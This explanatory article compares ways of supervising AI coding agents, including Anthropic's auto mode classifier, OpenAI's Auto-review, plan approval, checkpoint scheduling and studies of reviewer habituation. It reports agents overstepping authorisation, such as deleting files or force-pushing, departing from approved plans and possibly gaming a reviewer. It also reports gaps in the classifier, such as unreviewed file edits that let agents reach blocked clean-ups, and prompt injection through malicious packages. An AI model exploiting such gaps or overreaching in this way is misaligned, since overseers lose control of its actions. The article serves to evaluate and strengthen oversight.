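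The classifier sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that withholding these stops the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps out instructions an attacker has planted in a file. But the classifier also lacks some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

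The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. Only the actions it blocks go to a second stage, where it reasons at length before deciding. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

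The default rules cover all three harmful actions in the example of the developer with three agents:

- **Deleting `exports`:** the classifier should block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The developer asked the agent to free disk space but never named this directory.
- **Sending the passwords to an outside server:** this falls into a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who really wants it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
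- **Overwriting the live system's settings:** the classifier should block changes to production systems. But if the settings are in a file in the project directory, the agent can edit that file under step 2, and the classifier never reviews the edit.

### What happens after a block

A block does not normally interrupt the person. The agent receives the reason, often just the name of the rule, and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. The agent might compress `exports` instead of deleting it, for example. The developer sees a notification and can approve the original action from a list of recent blocks.

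The developer can also lift a block by writing to the agent, but the message has to be specific. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite the shared history of a project's code) lifts the block only if the message names the branch. Each such approval normally covers only one action.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the person gets approval requests again. Auto mode resumes when the person approves the requested action. Users cannot change these limits. In a non-interactive run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a decision.

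Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them, so the agent may have to guess more often.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Later versions extended this to interactive sessions on every plan, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

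### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before these changes.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked by mistake | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

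The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but read too much into something the user said. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force-push.

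At these rates, the classifier would block about one of the developer's 297 harmless actions each day and, on average, 2.5 of the three harmful ones. Even if the developer reviewed every block, they would make about four decisions a day instead of 300. If each decision again costs $2 and each harmful action does $1,000 of damage, the screen would cost about $517 a day, nearly all of it from the harmful actions it misses. Reviewing all 300 actions without the screen would cost $600 with a perfect reviewer and $3,192, including damage, with one who catches 13.6% of harmful actions.

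The result depends heavily on the stakes. If each harmful action did $10,000 of damage, the screen would cost about $5,100 a day, and the perfect reviewer would still cost only $600. This fits Anthropic's advice that users should keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

Few people review perfectly, so Anthropic compared auto mode with how users actually review commands. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the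 flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These rates cover only flagged sessions, and the gap between them may not be due to auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. If Anthropic's systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share with serious harm would look smaller even if auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in each group or the proportion flagged, so outsiders cannot check this.

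Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

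### What independent researchers found

Tests by outsiders have produced much worse results, partly because they used harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. At that rate, 2.4 of the developer's three harmful actions per day would go ahead.

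Much of the problem was that the classifier never reviewed many of the actions. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files in the project directory, which auto mode allows without review. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the underlying files. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks were deliberately ambiguous and that the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested the April 2026 version, which Anthropic has since changed.

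A second weakness is that a command's text may not reveal what it does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, and in one of their test projects it would also have deleted the source code. A person who sees only the command in an approval request would have the same difficulty as the classifier.

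One experiment used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys something, and a harmless twin of each task with the same command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The experiment replaced the classifier's usual model with one from OpenAI, so the figure does not describe the product that Anthropic ships.

Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, the software restores the earlier state. With Caper in place of the classifier in Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless counterparts. In one case, a user asked for a database migration that would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes,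 and the model blocked the command.

Caper would suit the deletion of `exports` because the deletion happens entirely on the developer's computer. Caper cannot undo an email or a payment, so it has to block the command's network access during the trial run. Wu, Chen and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who design a tool to behave well in a trial and do harm later.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests, but says that missing 11% of dangerous commands is still a lot. He wants more independent evidence that it stops attackers. For example, a malicious software package could contain instructions for the agent to download files before running the package's tests, and the download could steal data. Willison doubts any version of auto mode could prevent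 this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also have a model review its requests, but it sends fewer actions for review. It works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent reviews only actions that would exceed those limits, in the person's place.

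Codex could therefore delete `exports` without any review if the directory is in its workspace. Sending the passwords would require network access, which is off by default, so that request would go to the reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues note that most of the harms in their tests happen inside the workspace and would never reach the reviewer. In May 2026 Auto-review was still optional, and requests went to the user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026).

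When the reviewer refuses a request, it gives Codex a reason. OpenAI reports that in its own use, Codex then found an acceptable solution more than half of the time. The software stops the run after repeated refusals, partly to keep Codex from trying to game the reviewer. The news site Claw Times reports that in OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions. Anthropic's figure is 17%, but the two companies used different cases, so the figures do not show which screen is better.

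Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare three Claude models in auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each. No attempts succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is weak evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models even without it. By comparison, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the computer and no Auto-review. The experiment is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's screen helps, although the sandbox may account for some of the improvement. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review too late for the test.

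### Approval, screening or standing rules

Both companies' screens usually block an action and leave the agent to find another way. A screen can also pass doubtful actions to the person, and then protection depends on how well the person answers. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this arrangement in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software.

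They all supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three arrangements:

- **Approving every action:** participants allowed or refused all 18 actions.
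- **Model screening:** a model had judged each action in advance. It let eight through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The five actions outside these categories went ahead automatically.

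| | Approving every action | Model screening | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when people were asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, standing rules were reliably worse than approving every action but not reliably worse than model screening. Participants in all three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

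### Why fewer requests did not bring better refusals

In this study, the model screen sent all seven cases of overreach to the participants and removed eight requests about necessary actions. As a result, 70% of the remaining requests concerned overreach, compared with 39% when people reviewed every request. Participants still approved nearly half of the overreach.

One likely reason is that the requests looked the same in every group. They described the action without indicating whether the task called for it or that a model had flagged it as doubtful. A person who overlooks that a lounge pass was never part of the task is no more likely to notice with eight fewer requests to review.

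The day was also too short to show the main benefit that fewer requests might have, which is keeping people from tiring or answering out of habit. Participants needed only about two minutes to answer all 18 requests. Reducing 300 requests a day to ten might improve people's answers even though reducing 18 to ten did not.

Participants may not have seen some of the approvals as mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably find helpful. With that action excluded, people still approved less of the overreach when they reviewed everything (32%) than with screening (40%) or standing rules (61%).

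If the screen had refused all ten doubtful actions itself, it would have blocked every case of overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Whether the screen should refuse a doubtful action or pass it to a person therefore depends on how well people answer and how much harm a wrong refusal does. Auto mode reduces that harm by giving the agent a chance to find another way.

Standing rules failed mainly because most of them sent the decision back to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 cases of overreach reached them as requests, and they approved 133. "Never" rules stopped another 31 cases, and only 15 went ahead under "allow" rules. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach per person without stopping anything necessary, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it. Their choice was understandable,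 because they did not know what the assistant would try to read.

It is harder to explain why people with standing rules approved more overreach when asked. The difference cannot be entirely because some of the strictest participants chose "never" and so received no requests in that category. For spending money, 31 of 35 chose "ask", and 19 of them approved $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested. Even if the other four had been asked and had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 35% of those who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already been careful, but the study did not test this.

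Participants did not reliably follow their own earlier preferences either. Before the day began, they had said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" for an act of overreach later received a request to approve it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. People felt about equally in control in all three groups, so feeling in control is not good evidence of protection.

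The participants had no real money or data at stake. Late in recruitment, Yan also added people only to the standing-rules group, though the results were similar for the 94 participants recruited before then.

### Supervising the screen

McFarlane and Latorella warned that supervising a mediator takes effort, and the same is true of screens. The work begins with setting the screen's limits. In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent not to deploy anything and the classifier will enforce this, but the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen. Administrators also have to list the repositories and services the classifier should trust. OpenAI does similar work for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes the company's network rules, which allow expected destinations, block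 others and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

Some users don't let automatic screening approve certain kinds of work. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed checks each action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. Another has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

The next task is to look for the classifier's mistakes. Wrongly blocked actions are easier to find than wrongly allowed ones, because blocked actions appear in a list and the user may notice that the agent is struggling. A wrongly allowed action looks like any other completed action. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts included a block. This shows that the classifier is blocking actions, but it doesn't measure how many it wrongly allows.

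Someone therefore has to check actions that the screen allowed. At the 17% miss rate, about one in 580 of the developer's allowed actions would be harmful. A developer who checked 20 of them at random each day would find a harmful one about every 29 working days, probably long after the damage was done. It is more efficient to check the riskiest types of action first, and to test the screen with known harmful commands in a test environment, as Apollo Research did.

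These tests need repeating because the screen changes. Anthropic's published error rates come from a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and several later versions of Claude Code have added new things to block, so a team can't use the old rates to judge how well its current screen works.

This supervision would take the developer about 13 minutes a day, compared with more than six hours for 300 separate requests. Examining four blocked actions separately, at 80 seconds each, would take a little over five minutes. Checking 20 allowed actions in one sitting, at 20 seconds each plus a minute to get back to work, would take just under eight. For someone whose agent asks only three times a day, answering the requests directly would be quicker.

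The hardest part for the developer may be taking over when auto mode pauses. They may not have looked at the session for hours, and the classifier has just blocked the action they are asked to approve. That action is therefore more likely to be harmful than an ordinary request, though the classifier may lack information about the project. A careful developer would read through the recent blocks before answering, because approving the action also turns auto mode back on.

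## Asking at planned points in the work

In McFarlane's experiment, scheduled interruptions came at set times. An agent can instead schedule its requests around stages of the work, asking a person to approve the plan before it starts, check the work at points along the way, and review it at the end. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that effective supervision should happen mainly before and after an agent acts, because the agent works by itself in between.

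### Approving a plan before work starts

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the person approves the plan. According to Anthropic, the person can approve the plan and let auto mode review later actions, approve it and check each edit by hand, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. A person who approves a plan therefore also chooses how closely to supervise the rest of the work.

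Plan approval can catch a misunderstanding before it does damage, while the person still has the task in mind. If the agent plans to free disk space by deleting `exports`, the developer can strike that out, but only if the plan names `exports` instead of just listing "remove unneeded files". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command.

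People also miss faults that are visible in the plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5 through six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Three tasks began with flawed plans, and on those tasks participants' trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group. About half the participants could edit the plans. On average, their edits improved one flawed plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered the three perfect plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

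In another of these tasks, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that did not fit the description. The agent succeeded in 3% to 6% of attempts when it carried out the plan alone, compared with 22% to 23% when participants could correct it at each step.

Agents may also depart from a plan after the person approves it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, classified 6,623 failures that people described on Reddit. Of these, 11.5% were departures from the expected course, such as an approved plan, and only 1.8% were faulty plans. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. When 73 experienced users said which failures they had encountered, the ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit.

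One reason for such departures is that a plan is usually just text in the model's instructions, and nothing enforces it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. The paper scored compliance as the geometric mean of three measures, each with a maximum of 1: the share of planned phases that occurred, the share that came in the right order, and how free the run was of phases outside the plan. An agent that found the code and patched it but skipped the other two phases would score 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall.

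Compliance varied between models, and GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. Nobody had approved these plans, and the models are older than those in current coding agents. Still, software could use the same methods to remind an agent of an approved plan and to flag skipped phases.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

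The gap could also arise if people review plans and commands equally well but plans need changing more often. Suppose users reject 75% of the plans and commands that need changing and none of the others. If 52% of plans and 4% of commands needed changing, users would reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands.

Such a difference is plausible. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for a similar feature, recommends planning when requirements are unclear or the changes are far-reaching, and skipping it for obvious fixes. If Claude Code users do the same, their plans will contain more to disagree with than a command to run some tests. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for another draft, while refusing a command blocks a step in work the person wants done.

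Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, which provides some support for the company's reading. If users were equally poor at noticing faults in plans, they would reject only about 13.6% of plans for that reason, even if every plan were faulty. The comparison is loose, because the testers were not working on their own projects, and it is easier to notice that a plan takes an unwanted approach than that a command is dangerous.

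Both explanations are probably partly right, but neither rejection rate measures how often people notice flaws in a plan. A user might reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library, then approve the next draft without noticing that it deletes `exports`. In the study by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, so people can take part in planning and still trust flawed plans. Plan approval seems to work best as a kind of clarifying question that lets the person state preferences the agent doesn't know.

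### Reviewing the finished work

A review at the end interrupts the person only once and lets them examine the result itself instead of a description of it, but they can still miss a great deal. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

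Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. This improvement suggests that people should find out what they missed in their reviews, though practice may explain part of it.

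Checking an agent's work by reading the record of its steps is not easy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people struggled with the assumptions built into an agent's work, and that their idea of a correct answer could change as they checked.

### The cycle of checking and repair

An error that someone finds only at the end may have spoiled everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, therefore worked out when checkpoints during a task save time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, including booking a hotel and editing an image. The same cycle recurred:

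1. **Confirm:** the person compares the current result with what they expected.
2. **Diagnose:** if it looks wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct:** they tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** the agent repeats the work from there.

All 40 trials reached the first stage, 35 reached the second and 33 reached the third. In one typical error, the agent's log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July. Participants failed to identify an error in five trials. In three of these, they had noticed an unexpected result but thought the agent would correct itself later. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

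The model turns this cycle into an expected time. It assumes that once a step goes wrong, everything after it is wrong too until someone corrects it. Zhou and colleagues let the times vary between steps, but with equal times their equation is:

T(i, j) = C + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [(m − i)D + K + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
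| i | The last step the person has verified (0 at the start) |
| j | The step after which the next check comes |
| m | The first step that went wrong |
| T(i, j) | Expected time to a verified finish from step i, if the next check comes after step j |
| V(i) | The lowest T(i, j) for any choice of j; zero once the person has verified the last step |
| P(i, j) | Chance that steps i + 1 to j all succeed, found by multiplying their success probabilities |
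| F(i, m) | Chance that m is the first failure: P(i, m − 1) × (1 − the success probability of step m) |
| C | Time to confirm the result at a checkpoint |
| D | Time to inspect one step during diagnosis |
| K | Time to tell the agent what to correct |
| R | Time for the agent to redo one step |

The person always spends C. If everything is right, they continue from step j. Otherwise, they inspect the steps up to the first error, correct it, wait while the agent redoes the work, and continue from the last good step. The researchers leave K out when they calculate the schedule because someone has to correct every error no matter when the checks happen. The equation also leaves out the time the agent takes to carry out each step the first time, which is the same for every schedule.

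### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

Their method, dynamic programming, starts at the end and works backwards, so each calculation can use the results for later steps. Once the person has verified step 4, the only possible check comes after step 5. That check takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance that the person must inspect the step, wait for the agent to redo it, and check again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.30 / 0.85 = 1.53.

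After step 3, the person can check after step 4 or let the agent run to step 5. The equation gives 2.96 units for the first choice and 2.39 for the second, so V(3) is 2.39. Continuing backwards gives the rest of the table, with the best choice in each row in bold.

| Last verified step | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
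| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The person should therefore check after step 2 and again after step 5. The first two steps are the least reliable, with only a 49% chance that both succeed. If the first check shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the next check should come after step 3.

This schedule takes 7.51 units on average. Checking after every step would take 8.96, and checking only at the end, even after errors, would take 9.68.

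### The test with 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Each person also did one trial without an error.

Checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. It came mainly from tasks with early errors, where checkpoints cut the time by about 29%. They made little difference when the error came in the middle of the task and added 4.5% to the time when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference.

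The test probably favoured checkpoints. Six of every seven trials contained an error, whereas only about two-thirds of runs would contain one at the success rates the researchers assumed. Participants also had no main task to return to. If a developer needs 60 seconds to return to other work, a single extra checkpoint would take more time than the 36 seconds saved.

The exact position of the checks may matter less than their number. In simulations of the three tasks, where the steps within each task were equally reliable, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency. When the researchers simulated a task with a cluster of error-prone steps, the model's schedule had more checks there.

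The model also assumes that a person who checks always recognises an error. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 39% of the hidden defects, so a checkpoint may take time and still let an error through.

### Fewer checks for more reliable agents

The simulated agents had about a one-in-three chance of completing a task without error, in line with benchmark results the researchers cite. The tasks had only 8 to 16 steps, and agents in late 2026 are much more reliable on tasks of that length.

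Zhou and colleagues calculated how reliability affects the schedule of checks for a 16-step image-editing task. If each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, the model checks after nearly every step. The number of checks falls quickly once the success rate passes 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. In the five-step example, a 95% success rate for every step would also leave only the final check.

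But agents also take on longer tasks, and even a 99% success rate per step gives only a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without error. The next table gives the best number of steps between checks, calculated from the equation, for a long task in which inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing it takes 10.

| Chance that a step fails | Each check takes 10 seconds | Each check takes 70 seconds, including 60 to get back to other work |
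|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4 | 10 |
| 1% | 12 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 39 | 103 |

When steps rarely fail, the best spacing between checks is close to √(2C / (e(D + R))), where e is the chance that a step fails. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors should therefore run only about three times as long between checks, because a longer gap makes an error more likely and leaves more work to redo after one.

An agent's true failure rate is rarely known. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a benchmark figure and updating it as steps succeed or fail. But errors the reviewer misses would count as successes. If an agent fails on 5% of steps and the reviewer catches 39% of the failures, the agent will appear to fail on about 2%, and the software will schedule too few checks.

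### Irreversible actions between checkpoints

In the model, the agent can fix every error by redoing work. If step 3 of the five-step example deletes `exports`, the check after step 5 can reveal the loss but cannot restore the records. Even a check right after step 3 would be too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a request that arrives after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

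Saved copies help with some of these actions. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt so that the user can return to it later. Anthropic calls these saved states checkpoints too, although they involve no human review. They cover only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools, so they cannot restore a directory that the agent deletes with a shell command.

Planned checkpoints suit mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing the work, but an irreversible action needs an approval request immediately before it. Zhou and colleagues also suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. Users can set their own rules in Claude Code to require such checks, even in auto mode. These rules match the command as written, so a rule about the usual delete command might not stop a script that removes the same files.

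An agent can also put off the irreversible part until the next checkpoint. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task allows. The developer's agent could move `exports` to a holding folder and prepare the new settings for the live system without applying them, and the developer could then decide on both in one sitting. Moving the folder wouldn't free any disk space, so the checkpoint has to come before the disk fills up.

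## How scrutiny falls as requests multiply

Even with planned checkpoints, people who supervise agents will keep receiving approval requests for irreversible actions, and most of those actions will be harmless. Requesting approval for a harmful action helps only if the person still reads the request after dozens or hundreds of others they could safely have approved without reading.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

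The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human reviewers, published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

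The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, rather than six. The commands that got past the classifier were therefore also harder for people to recognise.

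Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the example of the developer with three agents, a developer who reviewed like these testers would have a 43% chance of refusing at least one of the three harmful actions if all three came up early, and a 14% chance if all three came up after 50 or more prompts.

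Even early in a session, testers missed 83% of dangerous commands, and late in a session they missed 95%. Repetition during the session can account for only the increase of 12 percentage points, though some testers may have arrived with habits from earlier work with agents.

### Weaknesses in the design

The testers were not working on their own code. They may have assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment, and some may have wanted to finish quickly and get paid. A developer who might lose `exports` has more reason to read each request. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the figure for everyday work could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

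Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the prompt's position at random. If it did not, the two groups may have differed from the start. Testers who approve everything within a second get through more prompts in an hour than those who read them, so the people who had seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers all along. Even random placement would not solve this problem if only fast testers reached 50 prompts.

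Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group. If 100 people had seen 50 or more prompts and five had refused, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands either, so some of the early refusals may have come from people who refused more commands of every kind.

Finally, Anthropic makes the classifier and used these results to justify turning it on by default. None of these weaknesses could easily explain a gap as large as 800 to 6. The decline during a session is much less certain.

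### Four hundred code reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a reviewer can approve, request changes to or just comment on. The 400 people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The study put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts.

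| | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely and 20% did not change. The rise was statistically clear only for pull requests from GitHub Copilot, which accounted for most of the reviewers. For the other three agents examined, the data were also consistent with no change.

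The researchers then looked at reviews of pull requests from people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those from people. By July the rate for agents had risen to 41.7%, while the rate for people had fallen to 29.1% in June and lower still in July, when there were few reviews. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, reviewers had not simply become more lenient or too tired to object. The comparison uses monthly rates for the whole group, because only 26 reviewers had enough data on agents to be tracked individually.

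Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). But better code could produce the same pattern, because equally careful reviewers would find fewer problems and so approve more and comment less. All four agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Pull requests did stay about the same size, so reviewers were not just seeing smaller changes.

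They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time, and found that approvals were associated with experience rather than time. But every reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that the pull requests spent most of this time waiting in a queue, so a long delay does not indicate that the reviewer read carefully.

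### Security warnings on computers and phones

Computer security researchers encountered this problem long before agents existed. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) built an app store for the longer of the two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They asked students to install and rank three apps from it on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and they had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They believed that the store had nothing to do with the researchers and that its apps might be unsafe.

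The 102 students who took part for at least seven days rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end. The rejection rate fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, or about 71 over the three weeks. For the unchanging warnings, the researchers' statistical model gives the chance p that a student rejects a risky app after n earlier warnings:

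ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.082 − 0.027n

| Earlier warnings | Estimated chance of rejecting a risky app |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 71 | 54% |

People responded better to the first warning after a break of a day or more. In the model, such a break helped about as much as having seen 29 fewer warnings, though this estimate is imprecise.

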